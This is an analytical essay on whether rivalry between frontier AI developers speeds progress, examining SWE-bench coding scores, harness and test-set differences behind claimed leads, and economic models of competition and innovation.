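# Does competition between frontier AI developers speed up progress? The test case of coding benchmarks

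## What the claim says and what would make it true

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability available. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), which tend to include programming problems. The best score often passes from one company to another within months or weeks. Many people who see this pattern, called leapfrogging, conclude that rivalry between the companies speeds up AI progress.

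For example, on 5 August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) claimed a score of 74.5% for the company's new model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. McKay's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1* reported this as the best result of any publicly available model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) claimed a state-of-the-art 74.9%. If OpenAI did take the lead, Anthropic had held it for two days, but the lead may not have changed hands, because OpenAI's figure left out 23 of the 500 problems.

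The wider claim is common in the press. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, wrote that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic had led to a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models. That may be right, but "race" could mean several things here, and evidence for a race in one sense can be no evidence for a race in another.

### How a SWE-bench score comes about

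The problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults in a program as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests with and without the fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 problems. The average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

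Some of these problems were unfair, for example because the tests required an exact error message that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI discarded any problem that at least one of the three considered seriously flawed, which removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining problems, and by the developers' estimates, fewer than one in ten of these would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

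One of the 500 problems concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed when it received the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The evaluator gives the AI model this report and SymPy's code, and the model has to find the fault and write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. The evaluator then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, such as one that checks that kernS returns the right expression for the user's input. Others passed both before and after that fix, and they check that the patch doesn't break something else. The problem counts as solved only if the patch passes every test. The score is the percentage of problems solved, so each problem is worth 0.2 points and a lead of 0.4 points amounts to two problems.

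A language model by itself only produces text. It needs software called a harness (or scaffold) to open files, run code and try again after a mistake. The harness consists of the model's instructions, tools, number of attempts and time limit. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly.

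Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that changing the harness alone moves GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, which is far more than the gap of August 2025. Weaker models can be even more sensitive. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on an easier subset of the original benchmark, depending on the harness. One remedy is to test every model in the same harness, as SWE-bench does on a leaderboard where models get a command line and no other tools. The harness also has to stay the same over time for scores from different dates to be comparable. When Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and limits on text length in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

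### Three versions of the claim

No company trains a frontier model in two days, so Opus 4.1 could have influenced only the date or presentation of the GPT-5 announcement, and even that is a guess. If rivalry drives progress, it must do so through a slower and broader mechanism than the exchange of August 2025, and there are three candidates.

Competition leads developers to release finished or nearly finished models sooner than they otherwise would. If this is true, we would see a shorter wait between the end of training and release, less time for testing, and launches that follow a rival's launch more closely than chance would predict.

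**Redirected effort.** Rivalry moves effort into the skills on which developers compete. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide costly investment among skills such as mathematics, coding and science, each trying to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can. The value of getting better at coding then depends on how well the rivals code. If total investment stays the same, the extra effort for coding comes out of something else, and the sign to look for is coding skill that pulls ahead while less contested skills fall behind where they would have been. (Developers in the model also choose how much to invest altogether, so a shift of effort and an increase in effort can happen together.)

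**Faster overall progress.** In this version of the claim, rivalry makes models improve more quickly across a wide range of skills for as long as it lasts. Most people seem to mean this when they call the competition a race, and it is by far the hardest version to establish.

The first version can be true while the third is false. Suppose a developer's best internal model scores 50 on some broad measure and improves by one point a month, whatever its rivals do. Without competitive pressure, the developer releases its latest model every six months; under pressure, it does so every two. After five months, the public has a 50-point model in the first case and a 54-point model in the second, and anyone following the announcements would say that pressure had sped up progress. After twelve months, the developer has just released a 62-point model in both cases. Under pressure, the public is on average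 two points, or two months, ahead, and that lead never grows. A chart covering the switch from six-month to two-month intervals would show a burst of acceleration, although the internal model was still improving by one point a month.

Releasing a model early may speed up or slow down a developer's later progress. It brings in revenue sooner, which can pay for more computing power, but it can also take engineers away from the next model. Release dates alone do not show which effect is larger.

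Competition could raise the best published coding score on a given day by speeding up AI progress overall, by shifting effort from other skills to coding, or by leading developers to release models earlier. A coding leaderboard is therefore a poor way to tell these effects apart. We need scores on many skills to distinguish faster overall progress from redirected effort. To distinguish earlier release from both, we also need to know when a developer had a capability, as well as when it announced it.

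### Compared with what?

Every version of the claim compares the actual world with an unobservable counterfactual, the situation that would have held without the supposed cause. The counterfactual should have the same technology and the same customers, but with rivals absent, fewer or further behind.

"The same technology" means the same chips on the market and the same known methods. "The same customers" means the same firms willing to pay for help with their programming. A developer's budget, staff hours and release schedule can differ, since rivalry might change them. Competitive pressure is the part of a developer's behaviour that does differ. Comparing 2026 with 2022 does not isolate competitive pressure, because the chips, methods and customers also changed.

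Removing a developer's rivals from history would also remove their discoveries, some of which spread to other developers. If the remaining developer then progressed more slowly, the cause might be the loss of those ideas rather than the loss of competitive pressure. Holding technology the same means assuming that the remaining developer has those ideas anyway. A lone developer would also collect much of the revenue that now goes to its competitors and could spend it on research, so it is not obvious in advance that it would be slower.

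The effect of removing all of a lab's rivals is also a different question from the effect of removing one, and people confuse the two. The economic model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps show the difference. In the model, labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but fast development adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share. Gan calculates how long the labs take to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

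| Situation in Gan's model | Months |
|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 |
| Three labs racing | 18 |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 55 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 |

In the model, removing one of five labs changes nothing, because four labs already put all the computing power it allows into capability research. Removing one of three adds almost ten months. Ending the race among three labs without removing any of them adds between 37 and 51 months, depending on whether the labs still decide separately or follow one rule. So evidence that losing one competitor would hardly matter does not show that competition hardly matters.

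The numbers deserve little weight. They are scenario calculations, and the 18 months for three racing labs is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set how strongly the prize attracts labs so that three of them would choose to race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that rivalry speeds up real developers. The long durations in the last two rows also assume that labs fear a catastrophe and believe delay makes one less likely. A company without that fear would have much less reason to go slowly once its rivals were gone.

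### From rivalry to a score

If rivalry does raise scores, it has to do so by some route. The main one runs as follows:

rivalry → spending, staff effort and release dates → compute and methods → capability → score

The middle of the chain concerns compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is computing power, and scaling is the improvement that comes from using more compute and more data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which rises as methods improve. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that doubles its compute and finds methods that are three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Money goes mostly to compute and staff effort mostly to improving algorithmic efficiency, although researchers also need compute for their experiments.

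An effect can shrink from one step of the chain to the next. In Gan's model, the pace of capability progress is φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is a lab's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's best model has capability F. Gan assumes that ε is one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1 months, an increase of about 23%. K doubles every six months in the model whatever the labs do, so rivalry can affect only x. Real developers can also respond to a rival by buying more chips, which the model leaves out.

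Some factors affect benchmark scores without changing a model's capability. Release dates affect when a score appears, whatever the state of the research, and engineers can raise a score by improving the harness. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, can lift a score without making the model any better at new problems. Epoch AI rates that risk as high for SWE-bench Verified. A patch can also pass the tests without being usable. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a review of AI-written patches by four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. It found that maintainers would turn down many patches that pass the tests. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, citing faults that remained after the 2024 screening.

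Competition and scaling can both explain the same progress, because they can be steps in the same causal chain. Suppose a developer doubles its compute because a rival has just done so, and its new model scores ten points higher as a result. The rival's move led to the extra compute, which produced the ten points. Compute is then a mediator, a step between cause and effect, so a comparison of developers that holds compute fixed would miss the part of competition's effect that passes through spending on compute.

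Rivalry does not necessarily deserve credit for all the spending, so we need to ask how much of it would have happened anyway. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an industry in which some companies race to beat the competition and others race to make money as fast as they can. A company with no competitors would still want the money. The same essay says the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, and attributes the speed of this growth partly to a chip industry that was already enormous and could switch its factories to new designs. When chips are scarce, a bidding war may determine who gets them and at what price without adding many to the total.

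Judging the claim takes six steps, in this order. The first is to work out what economics predicts, because economists have studied when a rival makes a firm innovate faster and when it has the opposite effect, and it is better to know this before looking at the data. The second is to check the scores for differences in harness and problem set before counting changes of leader. The third is to estimate how often the lead would change hands if no developer responded to any other. The fourth is to use that baseline to look for reactions, both in release dates and in the effort that goes into coding. The fifth is to find out how much of the progress comes from growth in compute and better methods, and how much of that growth is itself due to rivalry. The last is to study what rivals do when one developer pauses or delays a model. They then face a weaker competitor for a while, which is about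 as close to the counterfactual as anyone can get.

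## What economics predicts about rivalry and the speed of innovation

Economists have argued about whether rivalry speeds up innovation since at least 1942, when Joseph Schumpeter proposed that large firms in concentrated markets may be better at innovating than small firms in crowded ones. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the debate, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it did the research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. Rivals can raise or lower either profit, so the effect of rivalry depends on the market. Gilbert concluded that economists have plenty of clear models but have difficulty knowing which one fits a given industry.

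### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than an inventor in a competitive industry. The monopolist already profits from the old technology. The profit from a better one replaces that profit, so the monopolist gains only the difference. Economists call this the replacement effect.

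Suppose a service costs $60 per unit to provide, and the number of units that customers buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist does best by charging $80. It sells 20 units, makes $20 on each and earns $400. An invention then cuts the cost to $40, and the monopolist's best price falls to $70. It now sells 30 units, makes $30 on each and earns $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it.

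In a competitive industry, firms charge $60, exactly their cost, and sell 40 units in total. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of up to $20 per unit, because the firms would keep the old method if the royalty were higher. The inventor can therefore collect up to $800, and had no earlier profit to lose.

If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the inventor's best choice is a royalty of $45, which makes the price $55. That is below the old cost of $60, so the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge.

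| | Cost falls to $40 | Cost falls to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit before | $400 | $400 |
| Monopolist's profit after | $900 | $2,025 |
| Monopolist's gain | $500 | $1,625 |
| Outside inventor's gain | $800 | $2,025 |

The monopolist's gain is smaller in both columns. The difference can't exceed $400, the monopolist's original profit. But the replacement effect is proportionally strongest for small inventions. For a very small cost reduction, the outside inventor gains twice as much as the monopolist, because the competitive firms sell twice as many units.

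Arrow used "monopoly" to mean an industry that no other firm can enter. In his analysis, a firm with a temporary lead that newcomers can overturn was closer to the competitive case. No frontier developer is a monopolist in this sense, and even one with no rivals left would become a monopolist only if it could count on never facing new ones.

Arrow also assumed that inventors can stop others from copying them. AI developers mostly can't. In an essay that Lawfare published against the idea of an AI race, the writers describe AI knowledge as leaky: rivals quickly copy it, reverse-engineer it or distil it, which means training a model on another model's output. This matters a great deal for Arrow's ranking. If copying costs the outside inventor more than 37.5% of the $800, the inventor's gain drops below the monopolist's $500. For the larger invention, a loss of about 20% is enough. Gilbert found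 that, with some exceptions, models without exclusive rights reverse Arrow's conclusion and make competition bad for research. (Copying also lets more firms build on each invention, an effect that Gilbert's survey leaves out.)

Another problem with applying Arrow's result to AI is that it concerns inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce, whereas a frontier model is usually a new product. A monopolist with a new product can sell it alongside the old one and set both prices, but if a rival owns the old product, that rival may cut its price to keep its customers. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares these two cases in a formal model and finds that the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if and only if the new product is better than the old one. New frontier models generally are better than the ones they replace, so Arrow's result can't be assumed to apply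 to them.

### When the incumbent can lose its market

Gilbert and Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982 that an incumbent may innovate to keep others out. In the example above, suppose that either the monopolist or a newcomer will get the invention that cuts the cost to $40. The newcomer could use it to charge just under $60 and take every customer, earning about $800 and leaving the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would earn $900 with the invention and nothing without it, so the invention is worth $900 to the monopolist, which will outbid the newcomer. Without the threat of entry, the invention would be worth only $500 to the monopolist.

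According to Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), the general condition is that the incumbent patents new technology in advance if doing so costs less than the profit it protects by preventing entry. The incumbent may then leave the technology unused, in which case the threat of a rival produces more research but no better products.

Other economists questioned how often this would happen. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument depends on patents not being transferable. If a newcomer can sell its patent, the incumbent can let the newcomer do the research and buy the result. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) models a race in which nobody knows in advance when the research will succeed, and the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps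 earning its old profit until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies that a rival can affect an AI developer before releasing anything. A lone developer that expected a well-funded competitor next year might work nearly as hard as one that already had a competitor. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which the developer has no rivals and doesn't expect any.

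### Patent races

These arguments cover what an invention is worth to a firm, but not how soon it arrives. Economists study timing with patent-race models, in which several firms work towards the same invention and the first to succeed takes the whole prize.

In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each of n identical firms pays an amount x at the start for a success rate h(x) that stays constant throughout the race. A firm with a rate of 0.1 per month succeeds after ten months on average. The firms succeed independently, so their rates add up and the average wait for the first success is 1/(n × h(x)). With three such firms, the average wait is 3.3 months. When more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first success still comes sooner.

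In their own *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the model so that each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then keeps paying until one firm succeeds. Each firm then spends more when rivals join. A firm that succeeds today gives up the chance of succeeding later, but that chance is worth less when there are more rivals, so the firm gains more by hurrying.

AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre that a company commits to years in advance resembles Loury's upfront payment, while salaries and rented chips resemble Lee and Wilde's running costs. In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more rivals, but each additional firm also brings its own money. More firms usually spend more in total, and that alone could explain the faster progress.

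### Splitting a fixed budget

To separate the number of labs from the amount they spend, suppose that N labs divide a fixed research budget X equally. A lab that spends x succeeds at the rate a × x^e, where a is a constant and e describes how strongly the rate responds to spending. Each lab spends X/N, so the rate for the whole industry is

N × a(X/N)^e = aX^e × N^(1−e)

A single lab with the whole budget would have the rate aX^e. Splitting the budget therefore multiplies the speed by N^(1−e).

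| Value of e | Speed of three labs compared with one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 times as fast |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.5 | 0.58 times as fast |

With e = 0.5, a lab with a third of the budget innovates at 58% of the rate that one lab with the whole budget would, and the rates of three such labs add up to 173%. With e = 1, each lab innovates at a third of that rate, so splitting the budget doesn't change the total.

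An exponent above 1 is plausible when research has a high minimum cost. If a training run costs $4 billion and the industry has $9 billion to spend, a single lab can afford two runs, while three labs with $3 billion each can't afford any. Loury allowed for this by letting returns to spending increase at first and diminish later. The exponent of 0.5 in Gan's model is an assumption, and the right value for AI could differ between cheap experiments and full training runs.

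The formula also assumes that the labs' attempts are independent. If all three labs try the same ideas in the same order, they succeed at about the same time, and the industry moves only as fast as one lab with a third of the budget. With e = 0.5, this is 58% of the speed of a single lab with the whole budget, so the split causes a 42% loss rather than the 73% gain calculated for independent attempts. If the labs duplicate only some of their work and make the equivalent of M independent attempts, their combined speed is 0.58 × M relative to the single lab, and splitting the budget helps only if M is more than 1.73.

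Arrow thought research should begin along many different lines, because nobody knows at that stage which will work. He also pointed out that each later decision should draw on what all the projects have learned, which requires information to move freely among them. Competing firms may supply the variety, but they have a reason to withhold what they learn, which can waste effort. The value of M for AI depends on how much the labs conceal from one another and how much work they duplicate.

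Even if splitting the budget produces a real gain, rivalry may not be the cause. A single lab could set up three independent teams and give each a third of the money. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, developed the case in which total research does not depend on the number of firms. Rivalry explains the variety of approaches only if a lone developer would fail to organise it, perhaps because its managers all favour the same one.

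Finally, rivalry can change X itself or how firms use it. In the model of competing AI firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed within a fixed pool. Gan instead assumes that each lab keeps its compute when another joins, so total compute grows with the number of labs. We can't tell from either calculation what would happen if the same research budget were split among fewer firms.

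### Near-level rivals and distant followers

In Loury's model, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chance of success, so nobody can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), contrasts this with models in which research has a predictable result. In those models even a tiny lead can be decisive, because the follower knows it can't win and stops trying, and the leader no longer has to hurry. So it matters whether a follower still has a realistic chance of overtaking. Trailing AI developers seem to have one, given how often the best published score passes from one developer to another, although some of those changes may be artefacts of testing.

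Aghion and colleagues (2005) put the two situations into one model. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is ahead of its rival and nothing when it is behind. When competition is mild, two level firms earn 5 each, so getting ahead from level is worth 5, and so is catching up from behind. Now suppose competition becomes fierce, and level firms undercut each other until they earn only 1 each. Getting ahead is now worth 9, but catching up is worth only 1. Fierce competition therefore gives level firms a strong reason to innovate to escape it, but gives followers little reason to innovate to catch up.

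These two effects produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. When competition is mild, level firms don't try very hard to break away and followers have a good reason to catch up, so firms are level in most industries. A little more competition makes them innovate faster. When competition is fierce, one firm soon breaks away and the other rarely catches up, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower. More competition then reduces innovation.

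Aghion and colleagues tested this on UK industries. They measured innovation by patents and competition by the Lerner index, the share of a product's price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit. A low index indicates strong competition. Patenting was highest in industries with an intermediate level of competition.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this curve. Firms with successful inventions can charge more, so a high margin can be a result of innovation as well as a cause. Gilbert argues more broadly that market structure and innovation determine each other. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) note that patents are an indirect measure of technical progress. Their own model, in which goods last for years and the leading firm continues to invest, has different implications from the 2005 model.

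Margins may also reflect two kinds of competition that have opposite effects on innovation. Goettler and Gordon cite Vives (2008), who found that firms innovate less when they have more competitors, but innovate more when customers see their products as closer substitutes. Either change can reduce margins, so an index based on margins can't be used to separate them. In AI, adding a fourth frontier developer might therefore affect innovation differently from making it easier for programmers to switch among the existing three.

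Gilbert's reading of the empirical literature is somewhat more favourable to competition for new products. He found little evidence that monopoly promotes product innovation and some evidence that innovation thrives in more competitive markets. But he also complained that most empirical studies don't account for the conditions that the theory treats as important.

Of the models so far, the one by Aghion and colleagues best supports the claim that competition speeds up AI progress. Frontier developers appear to be nearly level, which is when the desire to escape competition should be strongest. Fast copying helps keep them level, but it also shortens any lead and so makes it less valuable. However, the model also predicts that as rivalry at the frontier becomes fiercer, developers that have fallen behind will give up.

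### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon studied the market for PC processors, which resembles frontier AI in some respects. Intel and AMD sold 95% of these processors, and the technological lead could pass from one firm to the other. Performance, as measured by benchmarks, doubled about every seven quarters between 1993 and 2004. Progress was also uneven, as the best processor improved by more than 20% in nearly a fifth of the quarters and did not improve at all in more than a fifth.

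The researchers built a model in which the two firms choose their prices and research spending every quarter, while consumers decide whether to buy a new processor or wait for a better one. They adjusted the model until its average prices, rates of innovation and other results matched the real data. They then removed AMD from the model and calculated what Intel would have done.

Without AMD, processor quality improved 4.2% faster. This difference is small. It would cut the time performance takes to double from 7 quarters to about 6.7, or by a little less than a month. But prices were 50% higher, and consumers lost $12 billion a year overall because the faster improvement didn't make up for the higher prices.

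Without AMD, Intel would have innovated faster because processors are durable. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older computer. Intel would still have had to compete with the processors it had already sold, and it could have persuaded their owners to upgrade only by offering something much better. It would also have made more profit on each upgrade.

The result depends on the details of the market. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, an Intel monopoly would have innovated more slowly than the two rivals. Competition also led to faster innovation when buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, and when a firm that was behind could learn from the leader moderately easily. When learning was very easy, the monopoly innovated faster because the leader gained less from being ahead. The monopoly was also faster when the weaker firm couldn't learn from the leader at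 all, because the weaker firm gave up.

Most AI customers rent access to a model, by subscription or according to use. They own nothing that could compete with the next model, and a developer without rivals could go on collecting fees for the old one. This removes the main reason why Intel would have sped up. Goettler and Gordon report that ignoring how durable goods shape demand reverses the effect of competition in their model, so the 4.2% should not be applied to AI. (Models that users can download and keep are an exception, since they remain available whatever their developer does later.)

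Renting makes the study's findings more favorable to the claim about AI, but fast imitation makes them less favorable. If knowledge leaks among AI developers as easily as the Lawfare essay suggests, they may be in the range where a monopoly innovates faster. Even for processors, nobody observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2% estimate depends on how accurately the model describes the behavior of firms and buyers.

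### Racing to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied real races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive of these structures. A team that spends longer on a structure can produce a more accurate one, but another team is more likely to publish first. Hill and Stein predicted that the most scientifically promising projects would attract the most teams and therefore suffer the most from haste.

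The archive made it possible to test this. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) describes how the study estimated each project's potential from characteristics known beforehand, identified teams working on similar structures at the same time, and assessed the results with objective measures of quality. Structures with higher potential did attract more competition, and scientists finished them sooner but at lower quality.

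Promising structures might simply be harder to get right, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publication and priority. The same relationships were weaker in this group, which supports the view that racing caused at least part of the decline in quality. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive began.

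Scientists race even though coming second still brings rewards. A separate study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. This penalty is much smaller than in Loury's model, where every firm but the winner gets nothing. Coming second is also worth something to AI developers, since the company with the second-best coding model still has customers.

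The structural-biology results fit the claim that rivalry leads to earlier release. They don't show that the whole field progressed faster, since someone may have to redo hasty work. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer can improve a model after launch, so releasing it early has less of a downside, though a flawed model can still do harm before the developer corrects it.

Liu, Kang and Yang tried to apply the same framework to AI, using 66,935 models that developers had adapted from other models and shared on the website Hugging Face. Adaptations released later received fewer "likes", as did those released in the same week as many others based on the same model. Later releases may have received fewer likes simply because they had less time to collect them, since the researchers counted all likes in February 2026. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, as Liu and colleagues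 acknowledge. The study provides some evidence that crowding reduces the attention a developer receives, but it can't establish whether racing makes models worse.

Rivalry might even delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI deployment, the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A developer unsure how customers or regulators will react to a new kind of product might prefer to let a rival release one first.

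### Predictions that data could contradict

Because the economic models disagree, asking what each implies for AI developers is more useful than looking for a single prediction. The observations in the last column would count against a mechanism if compute and known methods were otherwise similar.

| Mechanism | What we should see | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | A developer with a secure lead slows down | It improves its models just as quickly without a serious rival in prospect |
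| Threat of entry | A leader increases its research when a strong rival approaches | Its research doesn't change |
| Independent attempts | Labs make different discoveries, at different times | Labs repeat the same work and make the same advances together |
| Escape from competition | Near-level developers speed up, while distant followers give up | A developer keeps the same pace when its closest rival falls behind |
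| Racing for priority | Developers release sooner and test less when a rival is close | Release dates and testing times don't depend on rivals |

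## Assembling the coding scores and checking each claimed lead

Several of these predictions depend on which developer is ahead and by how much. Coding scores are the usual evidence for that, but many claimed leads are smaller than the error in the scores.

### Three years of records

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the 2,294 problems in the original SWE-bench. The model had no tools and had to write each patch after reading some of the project's files, which a keyword search had picked out. At one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the problems. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, its score rose to 4.8%.

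By August 2024, the best systems solved 20% of this set. That month OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified and reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, compared with 16% of the original set. The model was the same, so the change of problems alone doubled its score.

Since then, most of the records have come from developers testing their own models. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) claimed 49.0% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported 71.7% for a version of o3 that customers couldn't use yet. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* gives the scores of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's codex-1. Verdent, which sells a coding tool, gives the figure for Claude Sonnet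 4.5 in *Claude Sonnet 5*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the record at 80.9%, Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public problems in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, and no single benchmark has replaced Pro. Two of the latest results come from outside testers. Vals AI, which evaluates models, ran Verified with one harness for nearly every model until September 2026, and Snorkel AI, a data company, runs a newer benchmark called Senior SWE-Bench.

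| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Oct 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Verified | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Verified | Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 49.0% | Anthropic |
| Verified | Dec 2024 | o3, unreleased version (OpenAI) | 71.7% | OpenAI |
| Verified, 489 problems | Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 63.7% | Anthropic |
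| Verified, 477 problems | Apr 2025 | o3, released version (OpenAI) | 69.1% | OpenAI |
| Verified | May 2025 | codex-1 (OpenAI) | 72.1% | OpenAI |
| Verified | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 72.5% | Anthropic |
| Verified | 5 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.5% | Anthropic |
| Verified, 477 problems | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| Verified | Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | Anthropic |
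| Verified | Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | Anthropic |
| Pro | 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 57.7% | OpenAI |
| Verified, common harness | Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.0% | Vals AI |
| Senior SWE-Bench | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tied | 34.7% | Snorkel AI |

The scores in the table can't be read as a single trend because the test conditions differ. The fall from 80.9% to 57.7% reflects harder problems, and the rise from 1.96% to 33.2% reflects better models, easier problems and better harnesses. Even the same model's score varies widely with the conditions. Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the original set with the keyword search of Jimenez and colleagues, but Anthropic's figure for it on Verified was 22.0%, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

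Websites that collect scores add mistakes of their own. Codesota's entry on SWE-bench (Jimenez et al.) dates OpenAI's withdrawal from Verified to September 2025, five months too early. Keenable lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42% on 5 February 2026, yet 18 days later OpenAI still gave the record as 80.9%. The first leader on Verified is also uncertain, because Anthropic later reported a score of 33.4% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, one problem fewer.

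### How many times did the lead change?

If we count every row for Verified up to November 2025, the top score passes between OpenAI and Anthropic five times.

| Change of leader | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 15.8 |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 22.7 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 2.3 |

The number of lead changes depends on which scores qualify. The second change counts a score for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 69.1%, 2.6 points lower than the company had announced in December 2024. Before the release, Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the state of the art, which was true only if the unreleased o3 didn't count. If we leave out unreleased models, OpenAI takes the lead in April 2025 instead of December 2024.

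Repeated attempts cause a larger problem, because a developer can let a model write several patches for the same task and use another program to choose the best one. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 63.7% to 70.3%, Claude Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.2% to 82.0%. If these scores count and unreleased models don't, the lead changes three times instead of five. Anthropic then holds it from May 2025 onward, and GPT-5 never leads.

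Both ways of counting are valid, since a customer can also pay for several attempts. But one company's single-attempt score should not be compared with another's multiple-attempt score. A related measure, pass@3, counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts passes. In Verdent's own tests, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 76.1% to 81.2%. Pass@3 is more generous than choosing one patch because it doesn't require picking out the correct attempt.

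### Who was ahead in August 2025?

Anthropic's 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 covers all 500 problems, while OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 covers 477. OpenAI left out the other 23 because their solutions did not pass reliably on its computers.

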